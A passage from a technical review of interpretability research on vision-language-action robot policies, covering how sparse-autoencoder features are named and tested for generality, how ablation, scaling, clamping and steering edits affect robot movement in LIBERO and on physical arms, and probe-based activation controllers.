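How new these rollouts are depends on the policy. For OpenVLA, the names came from nine tasks per LIBERO suite, using 12 of 20 starting positions, and were tested on the other eight positions and on the tenth task. π0.5 repeated one task per suite in new layouts, with objects moved by up to 13 cm and rotated by up to 45 degrees. LingBot-VLA made further attempts at two tasks for a two-armed robot, lifting a pot and pressing a bell. The physical robot made five test attempts at each of two tasks.

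Other researchers can repeat this procedure and get the same names, but it requires the labels that an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary. A feature that tracks something that has no label gets no name, however important it is to the policy.

A feature with high precision may also track the stage of the task instead of the concept. Failed attempts can help tell these apart, but new starting positions don't, because the robot still grasps, lifts and carries in the same order. In failed attempts on the physical robot, features named for holding a lid fired briefly even though the robot never grasped the lid.

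A feature can meet the recall requirement and still miss 95% of the cases in which its concept is true. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use many features per concept, with 4,425 named features for 31 concepts for π0.5 in simulation. On held-out rollouts, the named features had a median precision per concept of 0.88 to 1.00 for OpenVLA, about 0.75 for LingBot-VLA and 0.62 to 0.85 for π0.5 at layer 11. Many names for LingBot-VLA and π0.5 were thus less reliable on new rollouts than the 0.9 precision required at selection.

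### Counting general and memorised features

Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features, or 79%, to be interpretable. An interpretable feature need not be general, because one that is active only in a particular scene also has a clear meaning. To sort thousands of features automatically, they compute four measures from the demonstrations:

- Episode coverage, $c$, is the share of demonstrations in which the feature is active at least once.
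- Onset count, $o$, is the number of times the feature switches on during a demonstration. It switches on when its strength exceeds 0.1 and off only when its strength returns to zero, so small fluctuations don't count as new onsets.
- Peak activation, $a$, is the feature's highest strength in a demonstration.
- Run length, $r$, is the average duration of an active period, as a fraction of the demonstration.

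The last three are averages over the demonstrations in which the feature is active. Swann and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on 30 features that they had labelled by hand, 15 general and 15 memorised. For LIBERO it gives

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

Suppose a feature is active in 95% of the demonstrations and comes on twice in each, for a tenth of the demonstration each time. If it peaks at 0.3, it has an 80% probability of being general. A feature with the same peak that stays on throughout every demonstration of one task, where that task makes up 5% of the dataset, has an 8% probability of being general.

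The classifier labelled most features in both policies as memorised:

| Policy and data | Interpretable in the sample | Features classified | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 34 of 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 31 of 40 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 30 of 40 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues tested the LIBERO classifier by holding out one labelled feature at a time and predicting its label from the others. It was right in all 30 cases, but the test was easy because they had assigned the labels using the same kind of statistics as the classifier and had excluded ambiguous features. The result is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on other features.

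The formula also penalises features that activate once per demonstration. Even if such a feature were active in every LIBERO demonstration, the onset and coverage terms would give it only a 38% probability of being general, and only an unusually high peak could lift it above 50%. Swann and colleagues describe one such feature, F1939, in their appendix. It is active in 73% of LIBERO demonstrations, always in the first 20 steps, and appears to encode the arm's starting pose. The formula gives it 27%, so it is classed as memorised even though it responds to the same pose in every scene.

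Swann and colleagues found a similar case in DROID. Feature F1381 is active when the robot grasps a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid. It was active in 116 of the 135 demonstrations whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, some of which involve lifting a lid that the instructions don't mention. The classifier gives it only an 18% probability of being general, because it comes on once, stays on and appears in only 23% of the demonstrations. They conclude that they probably underestimate the number of general features.

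These examples also conflict with the definition of an onset. The average peaks of F1939 and F1381 are 0.037 and 0.065, below the threshold of 0.1, yet both have an onset count of 1.00. For weak features, the calculation apparently differs from the published formula.

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. This is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data because DROID has its own classifier, with a constant of −1.78 and coefficients of 0.74, 2.36, 0.35 and −1.04. They justify the separate classifier by arguing that high coverage is better evidence of generality when the demonstrations are more diverse. A feature with 1.5 onsets, 50% coverage, a peak of 0.1 and a run length of 0.1 would have a 39% probability of being general on LIBERO and 61% on DROID. Part of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% may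 therefore come from the change of classifier.

The comparison with OpenVLA involves a different policy as well as a smaller dataset. According to the appendix, the OpenVLA checkpoint was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but the activations came from LIBERO-Goal, which the appendix also describes as the fine-tuning data. If the checkpoint's name is right, its features can't have been memorised from the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations.

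None of the four measures tests memorisation directly. A feature can have low coverage because it responds to a rare object, and it would then be useful in any new scene containing that object. A test for memorisation would have to change the scene, for example by keeping the event the same and altering the surroundings, which would make a memorised feature stop activating. Swann and colleagues computed their measures only on the fine-tuning demonstrations, though they also inspected some further examples by eye.

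### Weak evidence on knowledge insulation

If fine-tuning on a small dataset causes memorisation, protecting the backbone during training should reduce it. Knowledge insulation is a training method meant to protect the backbone. The action expert still reads from the backbone, but the action expert's errors don't change the backbone's weights. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting discrete action tokens.

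Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 trained on DROID with and without insulation. Without insulation, the median probability that a layer 5 feature is general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With insulation, it was 0.206. Episode coverage also fell and run length rose during training without insulation, and insulation appeared to reverse both trends.

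The differences are small, and there was only one insulated model, which started from different weights. All the medians are far below 0.5, so they don't show how many features the classifier would call general. Swann and colleagues say the results only weakly suggest that these measures track a model's generality. According to their appendix, both π0.5 models in the table above were trained with insulation, yet the classifier labelled 97.4% and 89.2% of their features as memorised.

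To find where the general features came from, Swann and colleagues also trained an SAE on SigLIP, an image encoder that had not been trained on robot data. In one LIBERO demonstration, this SAE's features were active more densely and without clear bursts at events. They infer that robot training produced the event features. A closer comparison would use the same backbone layer before any robot training, because SigLIP differs from that layer in much more than its training data.

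### Whether averaging tokens hides general features

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from how Swann and colleagues built their SAEs and named the features. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each step, then named the features by hand without systematically testing them on other demonstrations.

Swann and colleagues explain in their appendix that they averaged over the tokens in each time step because a time step pairs one observation with one action, making it the natural unit of robot behaviour. Single image patches also carry little meaning, and storing every token separately would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for one layer of their DROID sample.

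Averaging weakens information held at only a few tokens. If a direction has strength $s$ at $n$ of $N$ positions and is absent elsewhere, the average contains it at strength $sn/N$. If a bowl covers 10 of 768 image patches, its feature keeps 1.3% of its strength, and a fact stored only at the last word of the instruction keeps about 0.1%. Ahmed and colleagues look for facts such as "bowl grasped" at that last word. A room's appearance affects most patches and remains after averaging, so an SAE trained on averages should find more features for whole scenes, which occur in few demonstrations.

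This explanation is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it. They didn't train an SAE on averaged tokens for comparison or apply the four measures to their own features. Their SAEs also differ in size, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and in training data, which came from the policy's own rollouts.

Swann and colleagues trained some SAEs on separate tokens and found fewer than ten general features per layer. These features were often most active on the words "the" or "and". This seems to contradict Ahmed and colleagues, but the question is open because the experiment still averaged the 256 patches of each camera image into one vector, which diluted information confined to a few patches.

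The criticism of naming features by hand is weaker. Swann and colleagues checked that a feature's pattern recurred in further demonstrations before calling it general, but they checked by eye and measured no error rate. The percentages of memorised features come from the classifier, which doesn't use the names, and human judgement affected them only through the 30 training labels.

### Comparing SAE features with neurons, coordinates and random directions

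Ahmed and colleagues also applied their naming rule to other parts of the network to test whether an SAE is needed. In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 SAE features kept a decision name at new starting positions and 13 to 28 kept a state name, depending on the suite. Single neurons, raw activation coordinates, random directions, shuffled labels and an SAE trained on a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights produced no names that carried over to the new positions. On the unseen task, too, only features from the trained policy's SAE kept their names.

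The SAE's lead is smaller in some parts of the policies with an action expert. The table gives the number of different concepts with at least one name that held on new rollouts:

| Policy and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA expert, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA expert, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5 in LIBERO, both networks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
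| π0.5 on a robot, backbone, pot and lid on a stove | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a robot, backbone, stacking cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a robot, expert's last refinement step, stove | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a robot, expert's last refinement step, cups | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a robot, expert's first refinement step, either task | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In LingBot-VLA, the ranges for the SAE come from two training runs, and the ranges for raw coordinates come from counting high and low values separately. The SAE's lead was clearest for state concepts in the pot task, where nine or ten could be identified from SAE features and four from raw coordinates. Single coordinates can identify some decisions because many directions in an action expert track the movement it is about to produce. Raw coordinates did better than the SAE at the first refinement step, where the expert's input is pure noise.

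An SAE is also unnecessary for concepts that hold at every action token at once, such as an open hand. In the expert on the physical robot, 23 such concepts in the stove task could be named using raw coordinates, 21 using random directions and 22 using the SAE. In π0.5's expert in simulation, neurons came close to the SAE, with 6 to 8 named concepts per task against 7 to 10. The SAE did better on decisions about one particular step of an action chunk, with six named against one for neurons.

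Part of the SAE's advantage may come from having more candidates. At the LingBot-VLA layer, it had 3,072 features, compared with only 768 coordinates, each of which could pass with high or low values. The number of candidates is unlikely to explain the results for OpenVLA, where 4,096 coordinates produced no names.

Some features also passed a test of whether they respond to an object itself rather than to its usual place in the image. In π0.5, a feature for image patches showing the basket had a precision of 0.92, while the position of the patch alone would have given 0.09.

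A policy may encode a concept even if no SAE feature has been named for it. On the physical robot, linear probes found every concept in both networks, with a median AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random frame where the concept is true higher than a random frame where it is false. But only 14 concepts had named SAE features in the backbone for the stove task. The others may be spread over several features or lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

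The names were fairly stable across training runs. Two SAEs for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of them had the same name in both. Jin and colleagues found much less agreement between the five top-ranked features of different SAEs. The two results are compatible because small changes in score can completely change a top-five list.

### Names that hold and features that generalise

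The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Swann and colleagues report general features as a share of all active features, while Ahmed and colleagues report how many features keep their names. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of 16,384 features per suite kept their names at new starting positions. That is 0.4%, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general in the same policy. The remaining features in the larger dictionary are not necessarily memorised, since many may track quantities missing from the list of concepts.

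A feature can also pass the naming test and fail the generality test, or the reverse. Suppose a feature is active only when the robot has grasped the bowl in one of nine tasks, and all nine have the same number of bowl-grasped frames. Its precision for "bowl grasped" is close to 1 and its recall can reach 0.11, so it gets the name, and the name would hold at new starting positions in that task. By the measures of Swann and colleagues, it comes on once in 11% of the demonstrations and has about an 11% probability of being general. The starting-pose feature F1939, by contrast, fails their classifier but could be named if "arm in starting pose" were on the list.

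The test of OpenVLA on an unseen task is the best evidence of generality in either study, because the task-specific feature in this example would fail it. But the unseen task closely resembles the others, since the tasks in each of these LIBERO suites differ mainly in one respect, such as where the bowl starts. The tests of π0.5 and LingBot-VLA used only tasks that had already been used to name the features. Names that hold in these tests generalise to new layouts and, in OpenVLA, to closely related tasks, but not necessarily to a different room, camera angle or type of object.

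The intervention results have the same limitation. When Jin and colleagues suppressed features they had selected for one task in LIBERO-Long, success fell about as much on another task in the suite, which suggests that related tasks share these features.

DROID would allow a direct test because its scenes are varied, so features could be named using data from some buildings and the names checked on data from others. Training one SAE on individual tokens and another on averages of the same data would show how much averaging contributes to the apparent memorisation. The main obstacle is labelling, because the naming rule requires a label at every frame for whether each concept is true, and recordings of real robots have no simulator to provide those labels.

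## Testing what a feature causes while the robot runs

A feature's label can still fit on new rollouts even if the feature has no effect on how the robot moves. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature while the policy controls the robot and compare the result with unedited rollouts. They use several kinds of edit, and some of the results seem to conflict until one accounts for how each edit changes the activation.

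### Four edits and the questions they answer

Let $z_i$ be the current strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Each edit adds some multiple of $d_i$ to the activation:

| Edit | Change to the activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $-z_i d_i$ | Does the policy need what the feature contributes? |
| Scaling by $\alpha$ | $(\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i$ | How does the movement change as the contribution shrinks or grows? |
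| Clamping at $c$ | $(c-z_i)\,d_i$ | Does a high value produce the named behaviour, even at moments when the feature would be off? |
| Adding a constant vector | $\beta d_i$ | Can the direction change the behaviour, whatever the feature's current strength? |

Ablating or scaling a feature has no effect when the feature is off, so neither can show whether turning it on would start a behaviour. Clamping the feature or adding a constant vector can, but both may push the activation to values the policy never produces by itself. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at one moment and 0 at another, and its maximum in the recorded data is 4. Ablation subtracts 2 at the first moment and nothing at the second, while scaling by 1.5 adds 1 and then nothing. Clamping at 1.5 times the maximum, the level Ahmed and colleagues use, adds 4 and then 6. A constant vector of length 6 adds 6 both times.

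One control applies the same edit to a randomly chosen active feature, and another makes an equally large change in a random direction. Ahmed and colleagues use both. They also test a direction fitted to labelled data, which indicates how strong an effect is achievable.

### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues zeroed single features for whole rollouts on the 40 LIBERO tasks. They compared the features whose activity changes most at key moments of the arm's motion (event-aligned features) with the features most active around those moments, those most active overall, and random active features. The table gives success averaged over five features per group for OpenVLA and three for π0.5, with each feature zeroed in separate rollouts:

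| Part of the policy (unedited success) | Layer | Event-aligned | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (68.0%) | 31 | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone (about 96.8%) | 0 | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | 5 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| | 11 | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| | 16 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert (96.4%) | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
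| | 5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| | 11 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| | 17 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

Zeroing an event-aligned feature in OpenVLA lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, while zeroing a random one raised it by 0.7. Three of the five event-aligned features accounted for nearly all of the drop. Zeroing the most active features lowered success by 4.2 and 4.5 points, which could be due to chance given 1,000 edited rollouts per group and 400 unedited ones.

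The size of the edit probably doesn't explain the difference. Zeroing a feature that is highly active throughout a rollout makes a large change at almost every step, yet it did little harm. Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size, but their results can't confirm this explanation is wrong for complete removal, because they only reduced the feature to 60% of its value. That left OpenVLA's success unchanged at about 72%, and equally large edits in other directions had no clear effect either.

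OpenVLA failed in different ways. Without feature 19249, the arm failed to find the cream cheese it had to put in a basket. Without feature 16646, it made unusually large movements while trying to turn on a stove. These differences are more informative about what a feature does than the success rate is, but Jin and colleagues illustrate them with selected rollouts and don't count how often each kind of failure occurs.

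### The action expert's collapse

In π0.5, zeroing a single backbone feature lowered performance by less than 3 points on average, while zeroing almost any highly ranked feature of the action expert stopped the policy from working. This makes the expert's features important only in the sense that the expert is easy to disrupt, and it doesn't show that the features' names describe what they do.

Removing a feature whose specific role was "close the gripper" should spoil the grasp but leave the approach intact. In Jin and colleagues' example, zeroing feature 980 at layer 17 instead made the arm unstable. The unedited policy put the bowl on the plate in 97 steps, while the edited one had not done so when time ran out at step 220. The choice of features also hardly mattered. In the expert, the event-aligned group and the two groups of highly active features have fewer than half of their members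 in common, yet zeroing features from any of the three brought success close to zero at most layers.

Even random features sometimes had this effect. At layer 11, one random feature lowered success by 24.9 points, while the other two changed it by about 1 point or less. Layer 17 shows the same pattern. These figures are averages over four suites, so a feature that caused complete failure in one suite and no change in the others would lower the average by about 24 points. At layer 5, all three random features lowered success by between 21 and 25 points. Few features are ever active at that layer, so a randomly chosen one is more likely to contribute a lot.

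The fragility may arise because some features supply a constant part of the activation. When Ahmed and colleagues ran π0.5 on a physical robot, they found that all activations shared an offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length. If a feature that is nearly always on carries part of such an offset, zeroing that feature removes something that every later layer received during training, regardless of how the feature is labeled.

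Milder edits avoid total failure but don't reveal specific roles either. On LIBERO-Long, Jin and colleagues varied the scale from 0 to 1 and found that success rose from near zero to normal within a narrow range. They then chose layer 11 features that each matched an event in one task, scaled them to 0.7, and tested them on that task and on another. Success fell by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 on the other. In OpenVLA, removing features completely had a similar effect, with drops of 17.8 and 17.3 points. These features may still have a meaning that applies across tasks, such as "grasping", but we can't tell from success rates whether the drops reflect a shared meaning or general fragility.

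The collapse does not depend on one particular SAE. Jin and colleagues trained two more for layer 17 with different random seeds and tested all three from new starting positions in LIBERO-Goal. The average loss was between 67.0 and 88.7 points.

### When removal changes nothing

Grant and colleagues matched features to concepts by comparing the features' activity in tasks with and without each concept. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations. The π0.5 action expert and the action layers of GR00T N1.5 were unusually sensitive. At most layers of these two networks, 40% or more of the ablations lowered success by at least 50 points, compared with under 10% at almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert.

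Grant and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy, meaning that several features carry the same concept. Suppose three features each contribute 1 to a total, and a later layer starts the grasp if the total exceeds 1.5. Removing one feature leaves a total of 2, so the arm still grasps, but removing two leaves 1, so it doesn't. The policy uses information from all three features, but ablating each one separately wouldn't reveal this.

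A null result may also mean that the policy doesn't need the concept for that task, or that the feature accompanies the concept without affecting the action. Removing several features at once helps to separate these cases, because removing features that the policy doesn't use should be harmless even when they are removed together.

Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 randomly chosen active features at once in the π0.5 backbone. At layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%, and success on the other suites fell by 16 to 46 points. At layer 5, success fell by 9 to 19 points. At layer 11, only LIBERO-Long lost more than 3 points, and at layer 16 no suite lost even 1 point.

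The early-layer results are consistent with redundancy, since single features there had little effect. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the policy tolerates small disturbances of any kind but not large ones. The experiment didn't include a random change of equal size, which would distinguish the two. The decline with depth is expected, because an edit after a late backbone layer has few layers left through which to affect the action expert.

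### Adding a feature that the backbone doesn't need

Swann and colleagues got large effects from single features at layer 5 of the same backbone, where none of the single-feature ablations lowered performance by more than 2.4 points, averaged over the four suites. Starting at the tenth step of a rollout, they added a constant multiple of a feature's direction at every token position. They tested two features they had named from video, each on three LIBERO tasks.

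Adding F128, the alignment feature, made the arm move to the target object and hover above it without picking it up. Adding F1902, the transport feature, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to where the object belonged. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, the empty hand ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

These results help answer questions the videos left open. Adding F128 makes the hand hover. If F128 triggered the grasp, the gripper should close early instead, so "hand aligned above an object" fits better. Adding F1902 makes the policy behave as it normally does once the gripper holds something, which suggests that F1902 represents holding an object. If it signaled that the hand had reached the goal, adding it would more likely make the gripper let go. Because the experiment adds a constant vector, it can't show why F1902 normally grows stronger on the way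 to the goal.

The evidence is a set of described rollouts, with no counts of how often each behaviour occurred. Swann and colleagues also acknowledge that many features with a clear pattern of activity had weak or unpredictable effects when added, so F128 and F1902 are not typical. Almost any large addition would move the arm somewhat. When they added the directions of ten random features per layer at a strength of 300, the hand moved most for the first layer of the action expert, much less for later ones, and still less for backbone layers at the same depth. The support for the names of F128 and F1902 is that adding each feature produced a similar kind of behaviour across tasks, and that behaviour matched the name.

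The two sets of results on the backbone come from different interventions. Ablation subtracts only what the feature contributes at that moment, and other features can make up for it. Steering with a constant vector adds an amount the experimenter chooses at hundreds of image patches and every word, including where the feature is off. In the grasping example, removing one contribution of 1 changes nothing, but adding 10 starts a grasp even if all three features are at zero. Adding a vector to the backbone can therefore redirect the arm even though the policy doesn't depend on any one backbone feature.

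Some of the difference may come from how the studies trained their SAEs and what they measured. Swann and colleagues trained their SAEs on averages over tokens and described the robot's movements, while Jin and colleagues trained theirs on separate tokens and counted successes. An ablation that delayed a grasp by a second would not change the success rate if the robot still completed the task. Applying both edits to the same features and recording the arm's path each time would show how much these differences in method matter.

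### Scaling a movement the robot already makes

Scaling a feature can show a graded effect without making the task fail. Jin and colleagues measured how high the arm lifted a bowl in two tasks while they scaled features at layer 5 of π0.5's action expert. They tried three highly ranked and three random features in each task. At 1.5 times its normal strength, feature 948 raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and feature 846 raised it by 7.2 cm in the other at the same scaling. All 30 rollouts with feature 948 and all 20 with feature 846 succeeded.

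Feature 948 was one of the random features, so the ranking did not help find it. The experimenters also picked both features out of a group of twelve after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

A later experiment used different SAEs, one feature chosen in advance for each task, and 30 new starting positions. Multiplying feature 21 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl only 0.9 cm higher than it did without an edit. Amplifying a random feature by the same factor reduced the lift, so the bowl rose 2.2 cm higher with feature 21 amplified than with the random one. Doubling feature 21 gave a smaller gain of 0.6 cm, and removing it made all 30 rollouts fail. In a second task, amplifying feature 628 made the robot lift a milk carton higher than it did without an edit, but no higher than amplifying a random feature did.

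They also gave the policy an unrelated instruction that involved no manipulation. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, another sign of how much it relies on the scene. Amplifying feature 21 raised the bowl no higher than the unedited policy did, and not reliably higher than amplifying random features did. Amplifying the feature can adjust a lift that is already part of the task, but there is no evidence that it can start one.

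Jin and colleagues also scaled features in their trials with red and yellow chips, which used one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot. They kept the changes small because strong edits could cause large, dangerous movements. At layer 17 of the action expert, the more they suppressed the feature, the farther the hand ended from the requested chips. Results at earlier layers were noisier.

The trials show that the edits affect a real robot. They are weak evidence that the feature represents the requested colour, because almost any disturbance would leave the hand farther from its target. Jin and colleagues compared the distances with those in unedited trials, but report no distances for edits to random features. Reversing a feature for the colour should send the hand to the other chips. They say that reliable control over which colour the arm approaches remains future work.

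### Clamping a named movement

Names for movements allow a stricter test because they predict a direction. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features of OpenVLA at layer 20 on a task that they had not used to train the SAE or choose the names. They measured the share of steps on which the commanded movement had the named direction, starting from six to eight positions per suite. Five of the 14 cases illustrate the range:

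| Suite and movement | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction | Displacement after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, −x | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 21 cm |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 10 cm |
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 22 cm |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 10 cm |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 20 cm |

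The 14 cases cover seven movements, some of them in more than one suite. In 12 cases, a single feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. The controls never raised it by more than 0.08. The two weaker results are both for moving down, where the combined direction of all the features named for that movement raised the share to 1.00.

Combining features did not always help. For −x in LIBERO-Spatial, one feature alone reached 0.99, but the combined direction reached only 0.20. Features with the same name therefore don't all have the same effect.

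This is strong evidence that OpenVLA's commands depend on these directions. But the directions are named for the movement that follows, so the test doesn't show why the policy produces that movement. A feature for "bowl on the left" would need a different test, one that checks whether the hand reaches for the place the feature indicates.

### The reversed sign in π0.5

The same test on π0.5 moved the arm along the named axis in the wrong direction. Normally, 36% of the steps went in the +x direction. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for +x at layer 11 of the action expert, the share fell to 6%, but it was 48% when they clamped random features.

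They computed the gradient of the action with respect to the activation, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation increases the movement most. All nine named features they tested, and four directions fitted to labelled data without an SAE, pointed against the gradient for their own movement, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the reversal is real, although most of each feature's direction is unrelated to the gradient.

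Features that did push towards +x mostly had −x as their closest label, with a precision of 0.04 to 0.37, far below the 0.9 required to name a feature. When one of them was clamped, the share of +x steps rose from 36% to 100% and task success fell from 100% to zero. Clamping random features gave a +x share of 22%.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and that the names are still correct. The directions fitted without an SAE partly support this because they rule out the SAE as the cause. But the conclusion doesn't explain why a direction that predicts one movement should produce the opposite one.

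The way the action expert generates movements suggests an explanation, which the experiments don't test. As the expert refines noise $\varepsilon$ into an action $a$, its draft at a point $\tau$ between 0 and 1 is $x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and it has to predict the direction from noise to action:

$$a - \varepsilon = \frac{a - x_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The expert outputs the intended action minus the draft, so the draft has a negative sign. Suppose the intended movement is +1 cm and the draft has reached +0.9 cm, so the correction is +0.1 cm. If a clamp makes the activation represent a draft of +3 cm, the correction becomes −2 cm, and the action moves towards −x. Late in the process the draft is close to the final action, so a feature that tracks the draft would predict the movement very well, but increasing that feature would shift the action in the opposite direction. OpenVLA has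 no draft to correct, which would explain why its features have the expected sign.

This explanation is plausible because Ahmed and colleagues found that, on the physical robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at the last refinement step copies the action it produces. They caution that the names given to features at that step mix the decision with this fed-back input. To test the explanation, researchers could give the policy the same image several times with different starting noise and record the feature at the first refinement step. A feature that represents the draft action would change with the noise, while one that represents the decision would stay nearly the same as long as the final action did.

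## Steering behaviour through activations

Clamping a feature tests whether its label is right, and the same kind of edit can also change a robot's behaviour without retraining its policy, for example to make the robot lift a cup higher. Such steering succeeds if the robot shows the desired behaviour and still completes its task, which can happen even if nobody knows what the edited direction represents.

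### Directions chosen by the words they promote

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs without training a probe or an SAE. They worked with the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

$f_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ activates on the current input, and its value vector $w_i$ is the fixed direction it adds to the residual stream. As in the logit lens, multiplying a value vector by the output matrix scores every token in the vocabulary, which still contains ordinary words as well as action tokens. If "slow" and related words score highest, the neuron is a candidate for slowing the robot down.

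Robot training could have erased such associations, because the policy only outputs action tokens. Häon and colleagues therefore examined ten value vectors from each layer of a π0 model and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it came from. They looked for a common pattern in at least four of each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens, and found such patterns about equally often in both models.

One way to steer a policy is to hold a group of neurons at a constant strength. An experiment with OpenVLA in LIBERO-Long compared "fast" and "slow" groups, using 10 or 20 neurons, six strengths from 2 to 20 and 100 rollouts per setting. The hand's displacement was on average 27.7% larger with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups, and 148.5% larger in the most extreme setting. Standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was negligible or slightly reversed in at least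 one setting. The comparison does not show how much either group changed movement relative to the unedited policy.

The physical tests used a UR5 arm and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 75 demonstrations of lifting a toy penguin to varying heights and putting it in a basket, and on 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal to a plate at varying speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed, so steering had to select among behaviours the policy had already learned.

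Over ten rollouts per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest commands. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Steering randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, so the lower lifts were unlikely to be a reaction to disturbance alone. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

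Unlike the height test, the speed test was not closed-loop. The arm always carried out the unedited policy's actions while the computer calculated what each edited policy would have done. The "slow" edit changed the calculated commands, but the test doesn't show how a robot following them would have performed.

*Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies Through Sparse Latent Directions* (Khan, Boskov and colleagues, 2025) looks for directions among SAE features. According to *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the method compares contrasting pairs of actions to find features related to the action, then edits those features to change the policy's output. Features shared by both actions cancel in the comparison. For example, if the SAE codes for "move left" and "move right" are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), their difference is (2, −2, 0), and the third feature drops out. Anything else that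 differs between the two situations remains in the direction, so the pairs have to match closely in other respects.

### The smallest edit that reaches a target

A neuron associated with the word "high" does not necessarily raise a particular robot's arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead use labelled behaviour to fit a linear probe to a layer's activations, averaged over tokens. During a rollout, they change the activations just enough to bring the probe's estimate into a chosen range.

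Let $x$ be the averaged activation and $\hat\xi = w^\top x + b$ the estimate, which should lie between $\xi_{\min}$ and $\xi_{\max}$. If the estimate is too low, the edit $u$ has to satisfy $w^\top u = \xi_{\min} - \hat\xi$. Any part of $u$ perpendicular to $w$ would make the edit longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest edit is a multiple of $w$. Substituting $u = cw$ gives $c\lVert w\rVert^2 = \xi_{\min}-\hat\xi$, and therefore

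$$u = \frac{\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the estimate is too high, $\xi_{\max}$ replaces $\xi_{\min}$. If it is already in range, the controller does nothing.

Suppose the probe estimates how high the robot will lift an object, in metres, with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$. The activation is $(0.02, 0.01)$, so the estimate is 0.10 m, but the lift should be at least 0.20 m. The smallest sufficient edit is $(0.10/25)\times(3,4) = (0.012, 0.016)$, of length 0.020. The new activation, $(0.032, 0.026)$, gives an estimate of 0.20 m. Changing only the second coordinate would have taken an edit of length 0.025.

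Adding $(0.012, 0.016)$ at every step would raise every estimate by 0.10 m. An estimate of 0.05 m would become 0.15 m, which is still too low, and an estimate of 0.25 m would become 0.35 m even though it needed no correction. The controller raises the first estimate by 0.15 m and does not change the second.

The probe uses an average over tokens, but the policy needs a separate activation for each one. Buurmeijer and colleagues add the same $u$ to all $N$ tokens. For any token edits $\delta_j$ whose average is $u$,

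$$\sum_j \lVert\delta_j\rVert^2 = N\lVert u\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert\delta_j-u\rVert^2$$

The total is smallest when every $\delta_j$ equals $u$.

This controller gets its feedback from the probe and never measures the actual lift. It guarantees that the probe's estimate is in range, but the robot's behaviour also depends on the later layers and on whether the probe remains accurate for edited activations.

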